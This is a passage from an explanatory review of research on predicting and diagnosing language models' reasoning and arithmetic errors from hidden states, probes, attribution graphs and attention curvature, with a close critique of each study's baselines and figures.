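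Rai and colleagues also had to rank heads differently for arithmetic, because there are no bracket counts to compare. They used recall, which is how often a head supports the right answer, even if it supports wrong ones too. Recall is a looser test of soundness, but probably a better one for sums. When Claude adds 36 and 59, the last-digit path supports 85 and 105 as much as 95, and the rough path supports 91 and 93 as well. Each path would look unreliable if judged alone, but the two together give the right answer.

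Rai and colleagues report only accuracy for arithmetic and don't sort the wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the stronger heads prevented lost carries, errors of exactly ten or something else. A simple first step would be to count how many of Pythia's wrong sums were off by ten before and after the change.

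## Predicting a wrong answer from hidden states

Sorting wrong sums by cause requires knowing the right answers. A monitor for a model in everyday use would not have them, so it would have to detect errors from other signs, such as the model's activations. Researchers have trained probes to do this, both for single sums and for solutions thousands of words long.

The probes do very well on single sums, but on long solutions they do only slightly better than a classifier that uses simple features of the text. Recent studies disagree about how much the hidden states add.

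### Two probes on the same sum

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied how the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B adds two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. Gemma writes one digit per token, so the token after the equals sign is the hundreds digit. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and all but one of these wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit. A probe for that digit can therefore catch nearly every error.

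The detector uses two probes trained on the hidden state x at the equals sign, using 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers. The output probe predicts the digit the model is about to write, and the truth probe predicts the correct digit. If the two predictions disagree, the detector flags the model's answer as wrong.

One version, the circular probe, projects x onto a plane using two learned weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. It then converts the angle of the resulting point into a digit:

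θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

The ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, so neighbouring digits are 36° apart, and the function atan2 gives a point's angle from its two coordinates. Suppose the model is about to write 525 for 358 + 267, which is 625. For the hundreds digit, the output probe should give an angle near 180°, which stands for 5, and the truth probe an angle near 216°, which stands for 6.

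This matches the circular digit codes that Levy and Geva found. A plain linear regression did badly on the same hidden states, as one would expect if the digits lie on a circle. On a clock face with ten digits and 0 at the top, 3 and 7 are at the same height, so height alone can't separate them.

In the last few layers, both circular probes were right more than 90% of the time, even though the model got about half of these sums wrong. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as well. The best error detectors were about 95% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for subtraction, numbers up to 99,999, and Phi-3 Mini.

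A detector's flags would be less reliable on ordinary sums, because Gemma gets so few of them wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would catch about 99 of the 104 errors. It would also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

### Does the probe do the addition itself?

Both numbers are in the prompt, so the truth probe could in principle read them from the hidden state and add them.

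Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where probes recovered each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the truth probe only became accurate in much later layers. They argue that if the truth probe were adding the numbers itself, it should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were readable.

This is good evidence against the probe doing the whole sum, but not against it finishing a sum the model has nearly completed. By the late layers, the model may have added each column and have only a carry left to resolve. Wen and colleagues could read both the column sum and an estimate of the carry from Qwen3 4B's final hidden state. A probe trained on correct answers might combine these slightly better than the model does. Sun and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result. If so, it would be an exaggeration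 to say that the model has the right answer but outputs a different one.

The study also lacks a baseline that predicts errors from only the two numbers being added. Wen and colleagues found that errors are most common when a sum is just above or below the threshold for a carry. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, this happens when the sum ends near 00, as in 358 + 247 = 605. If Gemma makes errors on the same kinds of sums, a rule that flags every sum ending between 95 and 05 might catch many of them without any hidden states. One could check this by comparing wrong sums with correct ones that are equally close to a carry.

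### Word problems and second attempts

Sun and colleagues then tested the detectors on GSM8K word problems that need only addition. They replaced the original numbers with new three-digit ones and had Gemma write each step as an equation in a fixed format. Detectors trained only on plain sums were right about 85% of the time on these steps, nearly as often as detectors trained on the word problems. Gemma therefore seems to encode numbers similarly in both settings. When Gemma explained its steps in ordinary language, the best detector was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

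They also used a detector to decide which steps the model should redo. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model recompute the equation. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected only 16 errors and made one correct step wrong.

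The paper's introduction describes this as correcting up to 11% of the wrong steps, but that figure excludes the errors the detector missed. Sun and colleagues say the 685 steps were roughly balanced between right and wrong. If about 340 were wrong, the detector missed nearly half of them, and the second attempts fixed about 6% of all the wrong steps.

The 22 correct steps are also too few to show that asking again is harmless. Before balancing, Gemma got 94% of the properly formatted steps right. In 1,000 such steps, asking again every time would fix about 7 of the 59 errors, but making even 1% of the 941 correct steps wrong would outweigh that gain. This is a reason to use a detector to choose which steps to ask about again. But a calculator would find every error in equations with a fixed format, so the experiment is more useful for understanding hidden states than for correcting errors.

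### Reading a plan before the first step

A model can also get a word problem wrong by computing the wrong quantity. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for signs of this in small models trained from scratch on synthetic problems. The problems describe quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps every number between 0 and 22, so the hard part is choosing which quantities to compute and in what order.

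Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, skipping E. The training solutions contained only necessary steps, and the models learned to write such solutions almost every time.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model plans which quantities it will need before it writes a solution. They appended the name of one quantity right after the question and trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict whether the solution needs it. The probe also slightly adjusts the input embeddings, so they ran it on an untrained model as a control, where it did much worse.

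They then changed which quantity the problem asks for, which made the models compute unnecessary quantities more often. On these altered problems, the probe classified about 90% to 98% of all quantities correctly. But among the unnecessary quantities that the models went on to compute, the probe had classified 51% to 83% as necessary, depending on the dataset. Many of the unnecessary steps therefore seem to come from a faulty plan that is already present before the models write their first step.

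These solutions had correct answers, however. For wrong answers, Ye and colleagues examined the model just before its first wrong step, using another probe that predicts which quantities are both necessary and ready to compute. This probe was about 98% to 99% accurate overall, but for 39% to 60% of the wrong answers, it wrongly classified the quantity the model was about to compute as necessary and ready. So a sign of the error appeared one step ahead in about half of the cases.

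Both results come from checking the probe's readings for known mistakes. Designing a warning system would require measuring how often the probe gives the same reading when no mistake follows. The models were also tiny and trained only on these problems, so a general-purpose model may not plan in the same way.

### Three ways for a long solution to fail

Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer and can correct earlier mistakes, so the first incorrect line is not necessarily where the solution fails. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead defines failure by whether the model can still recover.

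They gave 35,854 hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 4B and 8B in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. Each model attempted most problems four times, for a total of 144,000 attempts per model. About 20% of the 4B model's attempts and 17% of the 8B model's ended in a wrong answer. They divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens.

For every wrong attempt, the researchers had the model generate new continuations from the start, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that. They ran 8 of these continuations, called rollouts, from each point, and 16 from some points that they examined more closely. The share of rollouts from a point that reach the correct answer, p, estimates the model's chance of recovering from there.

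This share can fall to zero and rise again, so they use the highest value at the current point or any later one:

V*(t) = the largest of p(t), p(t + 1), …, p(T)

where T is the last step. The solution counts as unrecoverable once V* is 0.1 or lower. This gives three types of failure:

- **Capability gap:** V* is 0.1 or lower from the start, so the model almost never solves the problem from any point in the attempt.
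- **Near miss:** V* stays above 0.1 to the end, so the answer is wrong but another continuation could still get it right.
- **Fatal step:** V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or lower partway through. Subhnil and colleagues call this type a PIT.

In these made-up examples, each cell gives the number of correct answers in eight rollouts:

| Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Failure type |
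|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Near miss |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Fatal step at step 6 |

In the last row, all eight rollouts fail at step 2, but half succeed at step 4, so step 2 was not fatal.

Capability gaps made up just over half of the wrong attempts, fatal steps almost 40%, and near misses 5% for the 4B model and 9% for the 8B model. The labels are noisy because they rest on few rollouts. If the true chance of recovery is 20%, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time. Each rollout was also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts could use about 16,000, so some capability gaps may be problems the model could solve with more tokens.

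### How much a probe adds to the text

Subhnil and colleagues trained a confidence probe to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer. The probe is a transformer with about 15 to 17 million parameters that reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at each reasoning step. At the final step, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

A classifier without access to the hidden states did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. It used eleven features of the text, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and average length of the sentences. The text of wrong attempts evidently differs from that of correct ones, and a probe could score well by detecting those same differences in the activations.

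Before testing the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe had to beat the best alternative by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The confidence probe led by less than that, though its lead is probably real because the confidence intervals exclude zero. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features also raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe captures information that those features leave out.

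They also tested whether a classifier could use transcoder features from layers 19 to 24 to distinguish problems with a capability gap from problems with a fatal step, given one finished wrong attempt per problem. For the 8B model, its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines, a gain of 0.055. For the 4B model, the gain was 0.049, just under the margin. Every attempt in the test had already failed, so these gains do not measure how well the classifier detects wrong answers.

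The same classifier did worse with hidden states than with transcoder features, and worse than the best baseline. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the transcoder features did better partly because there were 983,040 of them, 40 times as many inputs as the 8B model's hidden states supplied. They did not try a random expansion of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to sparse features. They also did not inspect individual features, so the result does not explain what separates the two kinds of problem.

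### Confident about the wrong failures

An AUROC of 0.81 doesn't show the large differences between types of failure. Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong attempt as missed if the confidence probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the 50% cutoff. More than 80% of the 8B model's attempts were right, so a well-calibrated probe would put the chance of success below 50% only when the hidden states strongly indicated an error. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

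The cutoff doesn't explain why the probe fails to detect so many more fatal steps than near misses. After adjusting for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of recovery at the start, the difference was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, but only 3.7 points for the 4B model. The probe may mainly detect how settled the model is on its answer. In a near miss, different continuations still lead to different answers, while after a fatal step nearly all of them are wrong and may consistently reach the same wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers agree, which would test this.

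A second probe read the same layers, but its training target for wrong attempts was the share of successful rollouts. For the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a random fatal-step attempt above a random near miss 76% of the time, while the second probe did so only 40% of the time. The two probes also differ in their attention and training schedule, so the change of target may not fully explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, a low score from one probe can't be taken as a measure of how badly a solution has failed.

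### Finding the fatal step

A probe could still be useful if it found the place where a solution became unrecoverable. Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

The rule places the fatal step a fixed fraction f of the way through the solution, with f chosen to work best on other problems. With f = 0.75, for example, it places the fatal step of a 21-step solution at step 15. This is a reasonable guess because fatal steps tend to come late. Their median position is 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labelled fatal step.

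For the 4B model, a probe that read the whole finished solution and was trained on the fatal steps found 46.3% of them. The length rule found 46.9% and did better than the probe in all ten training runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was trained on rollout success rates. It found 42.9% of the fatal steps, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With a different weighting of the training loss, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The hidden states may therefore contain a little information about the fatal step that length does not.

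Two technical problems make the negative result less conclusive. Because of an indexing mistake, the researchers read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the attempts, the state meant for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the experiments with the correct positions. The labels are also noisy enough that even an ideal probe would miss many of them. Subhnil and colleagues consider the noise the more important problem.

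Rollouts remain a more direct way than probes to locate the fatal step. A search that used them to check an average of 6.6 points per solution came within two steps of the labelled fatal step 80% of the time. But the search reused the stored rollouts that had produced the labels, so this figure isn't comparable with the probes' scores, and new rollouts would probably agree with the labels less often.

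### Why single sums are easier

When Gemma reaches the equals sign, it has already computed most of what it needs for the next digit, but none of this computation appears in the text. The probe reads the hidden state at that point and has an exact label, a digit from 2 to 9. Every example also has the same form, so the probe can rely on one fixed encoding of digits.

In a long solution, much of the relevant computation is written out in the text. A model that is having difficulty tends to write more, check more and change approach more often, and a text classifier can detect these signs. The hidden states depend on the same text, so a probe trained on them can easily learn to detect the same signs.

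The hidden states may also not contain the right answer. When a model adds numbers, it usually comes close to the correct digit, so the hidden states hold information that a truth probe can use. But a model that lacks the capability to solve a problem almost never reaches the correct answer from any point in its reasoning, and there is little reason to expect that answer in its hidden states.

The fatal step is also hard to identify because its definition depends on what the model writes afterwards, so the text up to that point may not determine whether a step was fatal. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no probe can recover V* exactly from the text so far if different continuations would lead to different values. This can't explain why the probe given finished solutions failed, and they did not measure how much V* varies between continuations.

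Part of the contrast also comes from the studies' different baselines. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors with guessing, while Subhnil and colleagues compared theirs with the strongest alternative they could find. A rule based on close carries might narrow the detectors' lead on sums, as text features did on long solutions.

### Studies that find more in the hidden states

Other recent work is more favourable to probes. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) generated several solutions to each problem and trained a probe with about 2 million parameters to pick the best one from the hidden states at the end of each step. On GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, versions of the probe had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72, while a text-only model of similar size scored 0.52, barely above chance.

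They calculated this AUROC separately for each problem, comparing only right and wrong solutions to the same question. Problem difficulty can't distinguish between these solutions, so the probe must be detecting something about the individual solution. Subhnil and colleagues, by contrast, pooled solutions to different problems, where difficulty helps predict which solutions are right.

The text-only model was a weak baseline, however, because Li and Zhu trained it from scratch on a limited set of solutions. The probe also matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of 16 comparisons, but a 7-billion-parameter verifier outperformed it on the harder benchmarks. A strong text model can therefore get at least as much information about correctness from the text as the probe gets from the activations. The probe's advantage is that it needs about 100,000 times less computation per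 solution than the large verifier.

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off for individual steps. Its probes have fewer than 10 million parameters and predict whether a larger language model, which also sees the right answer, would judge each step correct. The paper measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more errors with fewer false alarms. On three mathematics datasets, the best probe for Qwen3 8B averaged 0.498, compared with 0.514 for the best text verifier and 0.129 for random scores. Combining a probe with a verifier usually did better than either alone, which suggests that they don't detect exactly the same errors.

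In thinking mode, the probe scored higher than the best verifier for Qwen3 1.7B (0.403 against 0.371) but lower for Qwen3 32B (0.631 against 0.748). The 32B probe trailed only on GSM8K and was slightly ahead on the two harder datasets.

These results don't contradict the failure to find fatal steps, because the labels differ. Ni and colleagues look for incorrect steps, whether or not the model later corrects them. A sign error might be easy to detect but not fatal. A step might also be fatal without containing an error, because it commits the model to an approach that it can't complete.

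How well a probe predicts wrong answers also depends on which part of the output it reads. Li and Zhu compared probes that read Qwen3's entire output with probes that read only the final answer it writes after its reasoning. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, reading only the final answer raised the AUROC for Qwen3 4B from 0.67 to 0.88. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the reasoning often reflect a temporary mistake or doubt. Subhnil and colleagues read only the reasoning, and often missed its end because of the indexing mistake, so their probe may have stopped just before the most useful part. The 0.88 may be unstable, though, because a 4B model in thinking mode solves most of these problems, which leaves few with both right and wrong solutions to compare.

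### Is the probe only reading difficulty?

Models fail more often on hard problems, so a probe can predict many errors just by recognising a hard problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer, the hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.530 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. But the model failed more often on long prompts and problems with deep proofs, and this baseline did not include prompt length or proof depth. The paper concludes that, across different questions, the hidden states did not outperform every predictor based on the visible text.

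Problems that are hard for people can also differ from those that are hard for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe on activations from before the first written token to predict where GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would fail. The probe predicted failures better than human difficulty ratings did at every level of reasoning effort. The length of the model's reasoning matched human difficulty more closely than it matched the model's chance of failing. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe therefore seems to pick up something specific to the model, and reasoning length alone would predict failures less well.

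A probe may measure difficulty well even if what it measures has no effect on the model's behavior. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a difficulty probe for which surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation. When the researchers steered a Qwen model along the probe's direction at layer 15, the probe's readings in later layers changed as intended, but the model reasoned for just as long as before.

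## Tracing a wrong step through an attribution graph

A probe can give a wrong step a high error score without showing which part of the computation failed. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to use one tool to both detect and explain errors. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds an attribution graph for each step a model writes and uses measurements of the graph to classify the step as right or wrong. In two cases they also used a graph to choose a feature to change, and the model then gave the right answer.

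Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. Zhao and colleagues applied one of these versions, the Circuit Tracer library, to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

### From a written step to a verdict

CRV works in four stages:

1. A transcoder takes the place of the MLP in each of Llama's 32 layers. It has 131,072 features, and only the 128 most active ones stay on at each token.
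2. At the last token of a step, the method takes the most likely next tokens and traces their scores back through the transcoder features to the tokens of the text. This gives the step's attribution graph.
3. The method keeps the part of the graph that accounts for about 80% of the influence on those scores and summarises it as a list of numbers.
4. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

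The second stage relies on a simplification described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which holds the attention patterns fixed and adds back whatever each transcoder fails to reconstruct as a constant error term. The remaining paths between features are linear, so the contributions to a score add up. For example, if the score of "Multiply" got 5 from one feature, 3 from another, 1 from a third and 1 from the error terms, a cutoff at 80% of the total would keep only the first two features, which contribute 8 of the 10.

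To get labelled steps for training the classifier, Zhao and colleagues had Llama solve arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators, Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", and the GSM8K test problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. For the arithmetic and Boolean expressions, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and they kept only steps on which the judge and the program agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later calculation can be correct in itself but start from a wrong number.

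### What the graph measurements capture

The measurements are of three kinds. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Node statistics describe how strongly the features fire, how much influence they have, and how they are distributed across the layers. They also include the influence of the error terms, which gives the classifier a measure of how badly the transcoders fit a given step. Topological statistics describe the links, such as how dense they are, whether a few features act as hubs, and how short the path is from an input token to the output.

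Zhao and colleagues removed one family at a time and measured the effect on arithmetic steps. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones. All figures are percentages.

| Measurements used | AUROC | AUPR | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 28.92 | 37.09 |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 24.35 | 44.54 |
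| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 23.25 | 49.07 |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 26.83 | 39.19 |

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. No family is essential, so the families must share much of the same information. The topological statistics matter least, although they describe how the parts of the computation connect. Most of the signal seems to come from how strong the features are and how much they influence the output. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well each family performs alone. Those results would show whether the next token's probability and entropy, which don't require a graph, already perform well.

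### Errors caught and false alarms

CRV did better than every baseline on all three kinds of problem. The best baseline in this table can be a different method in each cell.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| AUROC, better of two probes | 53.63 | 54.41 | 56.02 |
| AUPR, CRV | 0.97 | 28.92 | 14.3 |
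| AUPR, best baseline | 0.38 | 5.59 | 10.80 |
| Wrong steps in the dataset | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| False positives at 95% recall, CRV | 79.17 | 37.09 | 79.61 |
| False positives at 95% recall, best baseline | 88.42 | 63.33 | 86.34 |

Random scores would give an AUPR about equal to the share of wrong steps, so the arithmetic score of 28.92 is about 24 times chance. The Boolean figures are noisy because a 0.2% error rate leaves only about 50 wrong steps in the test set.

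The probes are surprisingly weak, given that Sun and colleagues' probes were about 95% accurate on plain sums. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens in a step, which may blur a signal that is clear at only one token, though they report that using only the last token worked slightly less well. On Boolean and GSM8K steps, their probes did best on the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. CRV clearly beats these probes, but better-designed probes might come closer.

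An AUROC of 92 sounds close to solved, but errors are rare. Of 1,000 arithmetic steps, 12 are wrong and 988 are right. At 95% recall, CRV gives roughly this result:

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 366 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 622 |

Only about 3% of the flagged steps are wrong, but checking them all by hand would still take less work than with the best baseline, which would flag 626 correct steps. A random forest trained on the same measurements would reduce the false alarms to about 302. On GSM8K, CRV would catch 63 of the 66 wrong steps in every 1,000 steps, but it would also flag 744 of the 934 correct ones.

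The labels add further uncertainty. Llama gave a wrong final answer to about 9,250 of the 40,000 arithmetic expressions, but the dataset contains only about 1,900 wrong steps. Each solution can contribute at most one wrong step, so most failed solutions have none in the data. The strict agreement rule probably removed many errors, perhaps the hardest to classify, and the real error rate is likely well above 1.2%.

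GSM8K has the opposite problem: the judge marked about 580 steps as wrong, but Llama answered only about 320 of the 1,319 test problems (24%) wrongly. With at most one marked step per solution, about 260 of these steps must come from solutions that reached the right answer. Llama may have made and recovered from some of these mistakes, but in other cases the judge was probably wrong.

### Signs of an error or of a hard problem?

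The graph for a step starts from the step's last token, so it traces how Llama chooses what to write next, after the error is already in the text. Zhao and colleagues also built the graph one step earlier, before Llama had written any of the step. On arithmetic, the AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95, still higher than any baseline. On GSM8K, it was 70.32, slightly higher than with the finished step.

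They suggest that the earlier graph may contain signs of the model's plan. But, like the probes, the classifier may partly be recognising hard problems. Llama's final answer was wrong for 5% of the expressions with 3 operators and 47% of those with 10. CRV still beat the baselines when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, so the number of operators doesn't fully explain its lead. However, steps within one expression also differ in difficulty, and none of the baselines uses simple properties of the text.

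The total number of active features, one of the most predictive measurements on GSM8K, may mostly measure length. With 128 active features in each of 32 layers, each token adds as many as 4,096 to the total. If the count covers all the text so far, it is nearly proportional to the number of tokens. A classifier given only the length of the text, the position of the step and the size of its numbers would be a useful comparison and require little compute.

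CRV also transfers poorly between tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

A classifier trained on Boolean steps does worse than chance on GSM8K, so measurements that indicate an error in one task can indicate a correct step in another. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks produce different computational patterns. That may be right, but a classifier that relied on text length would also transfer badly, because length is related to errors differently in each task. In either case, CRV needs labelled errors from the task it will monitor. A classifier trained on all three tasks does about as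 well as the specialised classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, but 11 points worse on Boolean steps.

### Correcting 105 to 147

The more striking part of the paper is a repair. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and it multiplied too early:

| Step | Original solution | With one feature at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

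The original solution does each calculation correctly but in the wrong order. CRV flagged step 2, and the classifier's most important measurements showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. In the graph, Zhao and colleagues found a very active feature in the last layer, number 91814, that they associated with multiplication. They reran Llama up to the point of failure and clamped this feature to zero. Llama then added first and reached 147.

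This shows that the feature can affect which operation Llama writes next. It is weaker evidence about why Llama wrote the wrong one. The clamp, like Wen and colleagues' change in the last layer, may only have shifted a token's score, here by lowering the score of "Multiply". The two solutions diverge at that word, and once Llama has written "Add 7 to the result", the rest follows easily from the text. If banning "Multiply" as the first word of step 2 also led to 147, the feature would be no more informative than the word itself.

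It is also unclear how the graph led to this feature. A last-layer feature can influence only the token right after its position, so in a graph that starts from the end of step 2, the feature must have been active after Llama had written 98, too late to have caused the multiplication. Zhao and colleagues may have built another graph for the case study, or found the feature at the end of the step and clamped it to zero at the beginning. They also don't say how long they kept it at zero. Llama wrote "Multiply" in step 3, so either they had released the clamp by then or Llama can write the word without the feature.

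A cause further back in the graph would be more informative, such as a feature that misrepresents which brackets contain which numbers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces a graph back this way for a competition problem in which a reasoning model proposed the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". In the graph, "Wait" came mostly from formatting features and directly from the embeddings of input tokens. Neither the 70 nor any feature for checking contributed meaningfully, which gives a reason to doubt that the model wrote "Wait" in reaction to its answer, as it appeared to.

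### Amplifying a feature instead

In the other case, Llama had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41, but then treated the minus sign in front as −1 and subtracted, writing −1 − 41 = −42. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the signal for multiplication was too weak. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the wrong step, and Llama wrote −1 × 41 = −41, which is correct.

In both cases, the researchers knew which operation should come next and turned a multiplication feature up or down to match. The classifier could not have guided this choice, because its inputs are summary statistics of the graph, such as the highest activation, which don't show what any feature means. A person had to find the feature, interpret it and decide which way to adjust it.

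Zhao and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and they don't report how many other errors they tried to correct. A good control for the 147 case would be (7 × (5 + 9)) + 7, which has the same numbers and operations but equals 105. If clamping feature 91814 made Llama add too early there, the clamp would be steering the model away from multiplication in general, which happened to give the right answer for the original expression. Clamping other, equally active features in the last layer would show whether the correction depends on this particular feature.

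CRV takes a lot of computation for two corrected answers. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on 32 H200 GPUs, and they say CRV needs orders of magnitude more computation than other ways of checking a step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that one graph takes from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. At 30 seconds each, graphs for all 155,434 arithmetic steps would take 54 days to compute one after another. Zhao and colleagues therefore present CRV as a research tool, not a monitor for everyday use.

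### How faithful is the replacement?

Zhao and colleagues report that they ran their analysis on the version of Llama with transcoders in place of its MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph explains this kind of substitute model, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Researchers usually judge faithfulness by comparing the two models' outputs, but Olah points out that the computation may differ even when the outputs match.

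Zhao and colleagues report how the transcoders' training loss fell, but not how often the modified Llama predicts the same token as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that the modified and original versions of Qwen3 0.6B agreed on 98.7% of tokens. That is high, but differences accumulate over a whole solution. If each token had an independent 98.7% chance of matching, the two versions would write the same 100 tokens only 27% of the time.

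The constant error terms remove this mismatch only for the exact text they were computed on. They no longer guarantee a match once a researcher clamps a feature and the model continues with different words. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one number instead of another, which may be what a researcher needs to know about an error in the order of operations.

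Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a low training loss does not guarantee that a replacement for an MLP will preserve the model's predictions. They built an alternative to transcoders from the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token and correcting their output with a trained linear map. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

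They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. For Gemma 3 4B transcoders about the size of those Zhao and colleagues used, only 13% of the features had a close match in the other transcoder, and these made up 22% of all activations. If Llama's transcoders are similar, retraining them might produce a graph with largely different features. CRV's totals and averages could still be useful in that case, but a diagnosis based on feature 91814 might no longer hold.

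Results for arithmetic are more encouraging. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. In three public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that closely match these neurons, and removing their contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. When a feature is nearly a copy of a neuron, a researcher can make the same change to that neuron in the original model and see whether the answer still changes.

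Anyone can do that test on the 147 case, because the transcoders are available on Hugging Face, with a modified version of Circuit Tracer to run them. If feature 91814 doesn't match a neuron, one can still run the original MLP and add only the clamp's effect to its output.

### Graph measurements without transcoders

Graphs built in other ways avoid the replacement model. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, used the attention patterns that CRV holds fixed. In their graph, the nodes are tokens, and a link from one token to another has the weight w = −log a, where a is the attention paid. They then calculate a curvature for each link:

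F = 2 − √w × (the sum of 1/√w′ over the neighbouring links)

A link's neighbours are the links that enter its starting token or leave its end token. A weak link between strong ones has low curvature, which might indicate a bottleneck in information flow. For example, if a link has one neighbour on each side and all three links have an attention of 0.5, its curvature F is 0. If the attention on the middle link falls to 0.01, F falls to about −3.2.

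They added curvature to four existing detectors and tested them on solutions by seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often a detector leaves a correct solution unflagged, and how often its first flag in a wrong solution falls on the first wrong step. Curvature raised the score of ReProbe, the detector by Ni and colleagues, from 0.293 to 0.347, while simpler attention statistics raised it to 0.310. Curvature also raised the score of a detector based on other attention statistics from 0.326 to 0.347, and the remaining two gained less than 0.01. It adds about 18% to the time of the model's forward pass, so it takes far less compute than CRV. However, even the best detectors miss most first errors or flag many correct solutions.

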